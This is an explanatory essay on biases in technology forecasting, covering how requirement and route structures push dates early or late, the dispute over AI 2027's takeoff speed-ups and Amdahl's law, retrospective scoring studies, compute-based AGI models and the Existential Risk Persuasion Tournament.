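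The marble bets suggest that people who combine alternatives in their heads tend to underestimate the chance that at least one will work. If either of two independent routes is enough, and each has a 50 percent chance of being ready by 2040, the chance that at least one is ready by then is 75 percent. Someone who adjusts only halfway from 50 to 75 percent, and makes the same error for every other year, will put the median at about 2038 instead of 2036.

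Writing down a probability for each route avoids that mistake but allows the opposite one, a reverse multiple-stage fallacy, in which generous probabilities for many routes combine to a chance that is too high. For independent routes, the chance that at least one works is:

| Chance given to each route | 2 routes | 5 routes | 10 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% |
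| 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% |
| 30% | 51% | 83% | 97% |

A forecaster who gives a long shot a 10 percent chance when 5 percent is right has made a small error. Repeating it for ten independent long shots raises the estimated chance that at least one succeeds from 40 to 65 percent. Such errors also change the estimated date. If five routes, each uncertain by 8 years, each have a 10 percent chance of being open by 2040, the median date for the first to open is about 2041. If each has a 20 percent chance instead, the median date is three and a half years earlier.

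The table also assumes that the routes fail independently. Suppose six routes depend on funding in the same way as the six requirements in the earlier example, so that each has a 90 percent chance of working if funding is strong and a 10 percent chance if it is weak. Treating them as independent gives a 98 percent chance that at least one works. The correct figure is 73 percent, because weak funding lowers the chances of all six at once.

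This error is hard to catch when nobody writes the numbers down. Ten independent routes with a 2 percent chance each give only about an 18 percent chance that at least one works, but readers who are told only that a technology has many possible routes may assume that one of them will.

### Requirements missing from a route

Forecasts also come out too early when a route's list of requirements is incomplete, and the size of the error depends on what is missing. Leaving out something that will be in place long before the rest doesn't change the date. If a machine has ten similar requirements that proceed in parallel, each uncertain by 8 years, leaving one out makes the date only about five months too early. But leaving out a step that has to follow the others makes the date too early by the whole length of that step.

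Such omissions do more damage when the forecaster chooses the earliest route, because a route with a missing requirement looks faster than it is. Suppose two routes each need their own software and hardware, all four true dates are 2040, and each estimate has 8 years of noise. If the forecaster lists every requirement, the forecast is 0.8 years late on average. If the forecaster forgets the hardware on one route, the forecast is 2.3 years early on average, even though that hardware will be ready at the same time as everything else.

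### AI 2027 and Amdahl's law

A dispute over *AI 2027* was about whether its forecast had left out requirements. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published this scenario in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding in early 2027 and surpasses people at all mental work by the end of that year.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, gave the reasoning behind the second step. Their starting point is a *superhuman coder*, AI that can do the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Three more milestones follow. For each gap between milestones, they estimated how long human researchers would take without AI's help or more computing, and how much AI would speed them up:

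| Gap | Time for people alone | Speed-up across the gap | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence at every mental task | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 years |

These are medians with very wide ranges, and the first gap has a 15 percent chance of taking no time. Added up roughly, the medians imply that well over a century of human research would be done in about a year.

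Steve Newman objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, says that the part of a job that stays slow limits the speed-up of the whole:

overall speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

Here *s* is the share of the work that stays at its old speed and *k* is the speed-up of the rest. If 1 percent of the work stays slow, the overall speed-up stays below 100-fold, however large *k* is. The human-only times in the table add up to 118 years, so 1 percent of that work at human speed would take 14 months, which is longer than the forecast period, and 10 percent would take almost 12 years.

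Newman thought the forecast had left out many activities that could stay slow. The forecast's account of AI research centers on designing, running and interpreting experiments. Developers also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety. They may also need outside experts to judge a model's work in fields such as law.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had already allowed for some bottlenecks. They expected a superhuman coder to speed up coding about 100-fold but research only 5-fold, because experiments take time and people would still have to choose them. They also argued that a slow step needn't cap progress. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up at all, progress could still more than double if AI chose much better experiments. Newman replied that research consists of many different activities, so strength in one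 can't always make up for weakness in another, and that a 2,000-fold speed-up leaves almost no room for exceptions.

One commenter, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, suggested reading each milestone as a statement about AI's weakest relevant skill. On this reading, a superhuman AI researcher has to outperform people at whatever task would otherwise hold up the work. Newman accepted this reading in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone.

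The difficult activities still have to be automated, but the broad definition counts them in the milestones instead of the speed-ups. This makes the milestones harder to reach, so Newman said the estimates of human-only time might need to be longer. Lifland replied that the definition covers everything researchers and engineers at AI companies do to improve AI's research ability, but that he would mostly treat data collection separately and hadn't put much effort into setting the boundary. He also expected the gaps to close at around the same time, because months-long coding projects already demand the planning and judgment that other work requires.

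Newman's other prior was Hofstadter's law, the joke that a project always takes longer than expected, even after allowing for Hofstadter's law. One of the forecast's authors agreed that if their method resembles planning, it is probably prone to the planning fallacy. However, one author's median date for AGI had moved from about 2060 to about 2031 in three years, partly because AI kept doing better than predicted, which is a reason not to add a delay automatically.

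Greenblatt thought computing power for experiments was the more serious constraint, a question Whitfill and Wu's data couldn't settle. The forecast's speed-ups depend on the answer and have weak support. For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods and got speed-ups of 417, 26 and 24 times. They rejected the first as too high and chose 25, relying mainly on small informal surveys.

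The AI Futures Project later found an omission in its own 2025 forecast, which assumed that developers could use better algorithms "almost immediately" to train better AI. In mid-2026 the group added the training run to its newer model, which made the progress after automated coding somewhat slower. One author also gave a 25 percent chance that unknown sequential steps would make it take at least six months to get from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work.

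The same update also adjusted for omissions that made the forecast too late. The model has no term for AI speeding up chip research, so that author limited the same period to two, five or ten years in three-quarters of the simulations. Correcting only for missing bottlenecks would have made the forecast later without accounting for missing sources of speed.

The group's dates moved later after publication and then earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by November Lifland and colleagues expected AI that could replace a company's research staff to arrive in 2027. These changes don't settle the dispute, because whether the later steps then take a year or a decade is still a forecast.

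### Routes that contain requirements

A milestone with several routes, each with several requirements, combines both biases. The forecaster takes the latest estimate on each route and then the earliest of the results. If every true date is 2040 and each estimate has 8 years of independent noise, the average errors are:

| Network | Average error |
|---|---|
| One route with two requirements | 4.5 years late |
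| Two routes with one requirement each | 4.5 years early |
| Two routes with two requirements each | 0.8 years late |
| Three routes with two requirements each | 1.0 year early |
| Two routes with three requirements each | 3.4 years late |
| Two software approaches that share one hardware requirement | 2.3 years late |
| Two software and two hardware approaches, in any combination | 0.8 years early |

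The case of two routes with two requirements each is easy to work out by putting the four estimates in order. For bell curves with a standard deviation of 8 years, the four average 2031.8, 2037.6, 2042.4 and 2048.2, from earliest to latest. The earliest estimate belongs to one of the routes, and the other estimate on that route is equally likely to be second, third or fourth:

- If it is second, that route is complete at the second estimate.
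- If it is third, that route is complete at the third estimate, and the other route has to wait for the fourth.
- If it is fourth, the other route has the second and third estimates, so it is complete at the third.

The forecast therefore equals the second estimate one time in three and the third estimate two times in three. Its average is (2037.6 + 2 × 2042.4) / 3, or 2040.8.

When any software works with any hardware, the forecaster needs only one estimate of each kind. Two times in three, the two earliest estimates are of different kinds, so the second completes a working pair. Otherwise, the third does. The average becomes (2 × 2037.6 + 2042.4) / 3, or 2039.2. The same four estimates give a date 1.6 years earlier because they can now form four pairs instead of two.

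Adding requirements to a route moves the forecast later, because all of them must be met before the route is complete, while adding routes moves it earlier. A shared requirement has no alternative, so if its estimate is too late, the error makes the forecast later too, unless another estimate is later still.

When each route has many requirements, it takes many separate routes to offset them. For half the forecasts to fall before 2040 and half after, a network needs about 5 routes with three requirements each, 22 routes with five, or 710 routes with ten. But if developers can combine approaches freely, about four approaches to each of the ten requirements are enough, because those 40 approaches allow more than a million combinations.

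### Workarounds

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues that most technologies look more like this last case than like a fixed list. Developers can often replace a difficult step, approximate it, use brute force or redefine the problem so that the step disappears. *Technology Forecasting*, Branwen's essay, describes the typical pessimist as treating every step of one design as necessary, finding a step that looks very difficult, and concluding that the technology will fail. Critics of early aviation could have proved that no machine of the time would fly like a bird, but people flew with balloons and propellers.

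Virtual reality is a smaller example. A comfortable headset needs an image that looks sharp to the user. If graphics chips can't draw the whole image in full detail in time, developers can wait for faster chips or draw full detail only where the user is looking. A forecaster who treats faster chips as the requirement might therefore estimate too late a date.

Overlooking an alternative approach can make a forecast years too late. In the running example, the machine's mean date is 2044.5. If each requirement has a second, equally promising approach that the forecaster hasn't listed, the true mean is 2039.2. The forecast is then 5.3 years too late, even if the date for everything on the list is correct, and the chance of having the machine by 2040 is 56 percent instead of 25 percent.

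Branwen similarly argues that a long exponential trend may consist of several S-shaped curves, with a new method taking over when the old one levels off, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. So a proof that the current method will soon reach its limit doesn't show that the trend will stop. This is relevant to Sandberg's emulation forecast, which puts a ceiling on computing power.

Branwen gives the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as an example of parallel methods. The project paid for several ways of separating the isotope that a uranium bomb needs, and for reactors to make plutonium as an alternative. In 1944 researchers found that their planned gun-type bomb wouldn't work with plutonium from those reactors, so they switched to an implosion design. A forecaster who had listed the gun design as a requirement for a plutonium bomb would have ruled out the implosion device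 that the United States tested on 16 July 1945.

But the project's methods were less independent than a simple OR gate implies. By 1945 the uranium plants were working in sequence, with one plant's slightly enriched uranium feeding the next. A forecast that assumed any one of them would soon produce enough on its own would have given too early a date for the uranium bomb. The two main routes also finished close together. The United States dropped a uranium bomb three weeks after the plutonium test, so the plutonium route brought the first explosion forward by only about three weeks. Having two routes was useful mainly in case one of them failed.

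Branwen notes that the Manhattan Project was not constrained by money. Most developers can't afford to pursue every method at once, so they try alternatives only after their first choice has failed, and the delays add up. The project also succeeded, and we can't learn how often every method fails from projects in which at least one worked.

Branwen accepts two exceptions. The first is a limit that applies to every possible design, such as a law of thermodynamics. For cryonics, proof that the information in the brain is lost soon after death would be a valid objection. Multiplying low probabilities for dying in a hospital, prompt treatment and the survival of a particular company would not be a valid one, because each of these has alternatives. But a forecaster can check for alternatives and still arrive at a low probability, as Kaufman did.

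The second exception is a step with only one workable method. Branwen compares two ways of producing human genomes with many chosen traits. *Iterated embryo selection* would repeatedly turn embryo cells into eggs and sperm, combine them and select among the resulting embryos. It depends on controlling how stem cells develop, and Branwen thinks there is probably only one effective procedure for that. *Genome synthesis* would build the DNA from scratch, and chemists have many ways to join its components. Although embryo selection had a head start, Branwen bet on synthesis, because if one method stalls, chemists can switch to another.

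The reasoning is sound for making the DNA, but a synthetic genome would also have to work inside a living cell that can develop into an embryo. Every synthesis method has that requirement, so adding more methods doesn't remove it. Even when any one of several methods would complete a step (an OR gate), the technology may still need both that step and the next one (an AND gate), so the number of workarounds for the easiest step is weak evidence about the date.

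### Why the two biases may not cancel

With two routes of two requirements each, the average error was only 0.8 years, which might suggest that the early and late biases roughly cancel in realistic forecasts. That small error depends on all four true dates being equal and all four errors being independent. The same network can give very different results:

| Change to the two-route, two-requirement network | Average error |
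|---|---|
| None | 0.8 years late |
| One route will be ready 20 years before the other | 4.5 years late |
| On both routes, the hardware will be ready 20 years before the software | 4.2 years early |
| Both software estimates share one error, and both hardware estimates share another | 4.5 years late |
| The software and hardware estimates on each route share one error | 4.5 years early |

If one route is far ahead, the forecast depends almost entirely on the AND gate on that route. If the hardware is far ahead on both routes, the forecast depends almost entirely on the earlier of the two software estimates, so it behaves like an OR gate. A forecaster who doesn't know the true dates can't tell from the drawing alone which case applies.

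Shared errors have the same effect. Two software estimates that rely on one trend line will be wrong together, so a second route doesn't offset the error. But a forecaster who is too optimistic about a favorite laboratory may date both its software and its hardware too early, which makes the laboratory's route look fastest and the forecast too early.

Individual forecasts can be far off even where the biases cancel on average. In the unchanged network, a typical forecast misses by more than five years. As with a single AND gate, shrinking the estimates correctly and then simulating leaves no average bias. Simulating around the raw estimates instead makes every error in the first table of networks 1.41 times as large, including those where the forecast date is too early.

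### Drawing the network

A technology forecast needs a network with both kinds of gate, as in GERT. A forecaster could build one as follows:

1. Define the milestone precisely enough to tell whether it has happened, including any limit on price or scale.
2. Draw one complete route. For each requirement, ask what developers would do if it never arrived, and add any credible answer as an alternative.
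3. Imagine that everything on a route is in place today, and ask what could still prevent the milestone. Begin with the route that looks fastest, since a missing requirement may be what makes it look fast.
4. Draw each shared requirement once, and connect it to every route that needs it.
5. Where more of one requirement can make up for less of another, replace their separate thresholds with one for the combined total.
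6. Estimate a distribution for each date, shrink it toward past experience where there is any, and note causes such as funding that would affect several dates.
7. In each run of a simulation, draw every date once, take the latest on each route, and then take the earliest of the routes.

Branwen's checklist helps with the second step. It covers how many ways there are to build each component, whether any step has no apparent workaround, and whether a well-established theory limits the whole system.

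When several approaches share a requirement, each run of the simulation should draw one date for it and use that date for all of them. Suppose two software approaches depend on the same hardware, and all three dates center on 2040 with an uncertainty of 8 years. The machine's mean date is 2042.3. Drawing a separate hardware date for each approach gives a mean of 2040.8, which is too early because it counts one piece of hardware as two chances of success.

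Marking shared requirements also shows where to look for missing alternatives. In this example, a third software approach would bring the mean date forward by 0.8 years, and a second hardware approach that works with either program would bring it forward by 3.0 years. Looking for another way around the hardware is therefore probably a better use of time than thinking of more software.

When steps on a route have to happen in sequence, the simulation should add their durations within each run. Adding the steps' medians instead gives a different answer when long delays are possible. In AXRP's *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland gave a median of 2032 for automated coding and 2035 for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental tasks. His median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. Adding that to 2032 would give 2033, nearly two years before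 his median for the later milestone.

Checking will not find everything, so the network also needs an allowance for what is missing. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) divided the progress between doing well on a benchmark of AI research tasks and a superhuman coder into seven gaps, the last of which was for unknown difficulties. Lifland gave that gap 5.5 of about 42 months, and two professional forecasters gave it nearly 15 of 75. The paper's table has no matching row for unknown shortcuts.

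Allowing for unknown requirements lowers the forecast probability and allowing for unknown routes raises it, so a forecast that allows for only one of them is shifted in one direction. In the running example, adding an unknown requirement with an 80 percent chance of being in place by 2040 lowers the machine's chance from 25 to 20 percent. Also adding an unknown route with its own 10 percent chance of producing the machine by then raises it to 28 percent.

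## What scored forecasts show

A forecast for a technology that needs both software and hardware can be too late or too early, depending on the errors behind it. Most studies that score old forecasts record only whether and when an event happened, not how the forecaster arrived at the date, so they don't show which errors matter most in practice.

### Forecasts checked against actual dates

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that only two of the nine forecast features it tested were related to accuracy: the method and the time horizon. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. The project behind the paper verified 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says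 About Predicting Technology* (2026).

A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. For a forecast made in 1990 about 2000, the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives the success rates as 38 to 39 percent for forecasts up to 10 years ahead and 14 percent for longer ones. Fye and colleagues found that the forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early.

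Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later applied the same rule to 423 forecasts made at least 10 years ahead. They came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and fewer than a third were about technology. The rest covered subjects such as population and the economy. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, estimated that random guesses would succeed 21 percent of the time. These are the results for the five methods with enough forecasts to compare:

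| Method | Forecasts | Success rate | Events that happened | Average date error for those events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 49% | 52 | 0.6 years early |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42% | 25 | 0.4 years late |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 63 | 1.4 years late |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 64 | 0.8 years late |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 19 | 6.3 years late |

Across all methods, 236 of the predicted events happened, and their forecast dates were about one year too late on average. The other 187 had not happened by 2018, so their date errors can't be calculated. Many of them were forecast for 2000 or earlier and were long overdue. If these 187 events were even 15 months overdue on average, including them would make the average forecast date too early instead of too late.

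The same problem affects the large error for expert opinion. Nearly all of those forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study. Nineteen of the predicted events happened, about six years sooner than the experts expected, but another 39 hadn't happened. Mullins also suspected that the researchers had misread some of the 1964 forecasts, because the predicted items already existed. One forecast was that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942.

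Even a true average error of zero wouldn't show that gates cause no bias, because a sample with both AND gates and OR gates could have large errors in opposite directions that cancel out. A researcher would have to separate the forecasts by structure to find these errors, and neither study did.

### Forecasts for a fixed year

Kott and Perconti scored 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020, taken from works published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel. Ten senior U.S. Army scientists each rated the forecasts they felt qualified to judge, from 0 to 1. A forecast scored 1 if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a tested system, offered one for sale or was using one. The average score was 0.76.

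This rule penalizes forecast dates that were too early but almost never those that were too late. A forecast earns full marks whether the technology arrived in 2005 or 2020. Fifteen of the 81 forecasts scored below one half. A low score means that the forecast was too early, except for a few predictions that something would *not* exist by 2020, such as laser weapons on vehicles and aircraft. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they didn't count technologies that arrived without being forecast, though they consider such omissions just as serious an error. The gap between their 0.76 and the 14 percent that Fye and colleagues found for long-range forecasts is therefore weak evidence of which forecasters were better.

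Forecasts about sensing, communications and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, found a similar pattern in 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 for the rest of the century. About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, but fewer than half of all 100 were both good and timely. Most of the 100 predicted developments had not happened by 2000, so their forecast dates were too early.

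AND gates could explain the difference between fields. A new weapon may need new materials, a power source and a factory as well as electronics, and forecasters who overlook one of these will expect the weapon too soon. Albright suggested a simpler explanation, that computing already had steady trends in cost and performance that forecasters could extend. Neither study counted requirements, so we can't use them to tell these explanations apart.

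Kott and Perconti also made scoring easier by removing conditions from forecasts, though those conditions would have been useful evidence. Where a source wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 if a certain line of research made enough progress, they recorded only that it would be available by 2020.

### Why projects finish late

Estimated completion dates for large projects are more consistently too early. Most of Trietsch and Baker's nine projects overran their estimates, and the Sydney Opera House opened in 1973, ten years after its planned date. Famous overruns are a poor sample because people remember the worst ones, but experiments on the planning fallacy found that people also tend to underestimate how long ordinary personal tasks will take.

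A project plan gives the date when one team will finish one design, whereas most technology forecasts concern the first success by anyone. A technology can therefore arrive early even when the average project runs late. Suppose three teams each plan to finish the machine in 2040, and their actual dates average 2044 and vary independently with a standard deviation of 8 years. The average project is four years late, but the first machine arrives in about 2037 on average, nearly three years before the planned date. A forecaster who adds a typical overrun to one laboratory's schedule may predict too late a date for the technology, even if the date is right for that laboratory.

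Plans also have to win approval, and a sponsor choosing among proposals tends to pick one whose schedule is too optimistic, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. New Space Economy adds that a company may describe a product as nearly ready to attract customers or capital. An outsider forecasting the technology usually has less to gain from an early date.

People who work on a technology may also be unusually optimistic about it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to enter a field. In an old collection of predictions, the median date from researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) was about two decades earlier than the median from other AI researchers. The AGI researchers might also have known more, so it is unclear how much of the gap is bias.

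Outsiders can make the opposite mistake and forecast too late, because they may not know which steps insiders have already found a way to avoid. They may allow time for a requirement that nobody in the field still considers necessary. Overruns are good evidence that planned dates are too early, but they don't contradict the reasons an outsider's forecast comes out late.

### The compute-based AI models

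Cotra's 2020 report gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, and Davidson's 2023 model gave 2040. Later data can test their assumptions about how fast effective compute would grow. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that John Crox assessed Davidson's model using Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. *Takeoff speeds update* puts the model's assumed growth in effective compute at about 2.5 times a year.

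| Growth per year | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Computing used for training | about 1.9× | 3.6× |
| Effective compute | about 2.5× | 10.7× |

The other two assumptions imply the figure of 1.9. Davidson and Cotra made their largest error on algorithms. They came close on spending and the price of computing, but neither allowed for companies running each training job for longer.

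These growth rates alone can account for the late dates. According to Astral Codex Ten, the models had a gap of about 12 orders of magnitude to close. Starting in 2020, growth of 2.5 times a year would close it in 30 years, in 2050. Growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in less than 12 years, in about 2032. Correcting only the growth rate for algorithms gives about 2036. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's full model, which also includes AI speeding up research, the date moved to 2030.

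The possible need for several advances did affect one of Cotra's inputs, however. Cotra's main source on algorithms found that the computing needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, both because researchers find it easier to improve a narrow benchmark and because such a system might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. In the simple calculation above, replacing 1.7 with 1.3 makes the date between six and seven years later. This is the clearest sign in these records that assuming a need for several advances made a forecast later, although Cotra didn't say how much each reason contributed to the adjustment.

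Cotra also described this as the part of the model that had received the least attention. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, criticized the model for entering growth rates as single values instead of distributions. Including the uncertainty would have given early dates more probability. The published model gave less than a 10 percent chance that AGI would arrive as soon as many forecasters now expect.

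Only the inputs have been compared with actual outcomes. There is no agreed date for AGI against which to score the medians of 2050 and 2040, so calling them too late means comparing them with newer forecasts. The assumed threshold could also be wrong. Setting it ten times too high makes the date two and a half years late at the growth rates the models assumed, and about one year late at the measured rate.

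Compute-based forecasts have also come out too early. In 1988 Moravec compared computers with the brain and forecast AGI for 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The 1988 forecast fits the early bias expected from an incomplete list of requirements, because hardware as fast as a brain is not enough without a way to train or program it. But Moravec might instead have set the hardware threshold too low, and we can't tell from the miss alone which error was responsible.

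### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about risks to humanity and the technologies related to them. Of these, 80 were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions, and 89 were experts. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that participants had given to what actually happened in AI:

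| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress. But all four outcomes depend on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Each question was about a single score or prize and listed no requirements. Participants may have had requirements in mind, but underestimating the trend is enough to explain the result.

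The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times the actual amount. These technologies need factories, cheap energy and buyers all at once, so they seem to depend on more conditions than a benchmark score does. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but they show that the participants didn't underestimate progress in every technology.

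### Forecasting the same milestone whole and in parts

A forecast date can be too late because the forecaster assumed progress would be too slow, set the requirements too high or used the wrong structure. Comparing the forecast date with the actual date measures the combined effect of these errors. To isolate the effect of structure, researchers would need two kinds of forecast for the same milestone, one that estimates it as a whole and one that combines estimates for its parts.

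The tournament nearly provided such a comparison. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put superforecasters' estimates of computing prices, spending and algorithmic progress into Cotra's model. The model then gave about a 35 percent chance that developers could obtain enough computing for transformative AI by 2070, and implied a median date of around 2090. When asked directly, the median superforecaster gave transformative AI a 3.75 percent chance by 2070, so the forecast built from separate estimates was much earlier than the direct one.

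This doesn't show that breaking a forecast into parts makes it earlier. The direct question required world output to grow by more than 15 percent in a year, which takes more than sufficient computing. The superforecasters gave 13 percent for a milestone defined by AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound change. They also never estimated how much computing was needed, so Hadshar used Cotra's figures, and many of the superforecasters would probably have rejected the model. Some of their forecasts for the parts were also too slow. Their median for the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, which developers had already exceeded by 2023.

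A good test would randomly assign forecasters to three groups. The first would give a probability distribution over dates for the milestone. The second would receive a list of requirements and give a distribution for each, which the researchers would combine by simulation. The third would do the same with a list it wrote itself. Random assignment would spread general optimism and pessimism about technology evenly across the groups, so a consistent difference between the first two would come from forecasting in parts. A difference between the second and third would show the effect of having forecasters choose the requirements.

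The researchers should also record when each requirement is met. Suppose the combined forecast is 2040, the last listed requirement is ready in 2037, and the machine arrives in 2035. The forecast is five years too late. Three of those years come from the estimated dates and how the forecaster combined them, and the other two come from listing a requirement the machine didn't need. A milestone that arrives before one of its listed requirements is direct evidence that the list was wrong. The researchers should count events that haven't happened by the end of the study as "later than" that date, since dropping them would hide forecasts that were too early.

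The test would need many milestones. If the whole and combined forecasts differ by 2 years on average, with a standard deviation of 8 years across milestones, researchers would need about 125 independent milestones for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, notes that experiments on long-range forecasts also take at least ten years to produce results. Milestones a year or two away would give results sooner, but people might make different mistakes when forecasting over such short periods.

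Researchers could start with the old forecasts that Mullins and others have already checked, and go back to the original documents to note which dates the forecasters derived from requirements. That would take less work, but it would share a weakness Muehlhauser found in most studies of forecasting accuracy, which is that they can't show what caused one set of forecasts to do better than another. Forecasters may list requirements mainly for milestones that already look difficult, and forecasts of those milestones might have had different errors whatever method was used.
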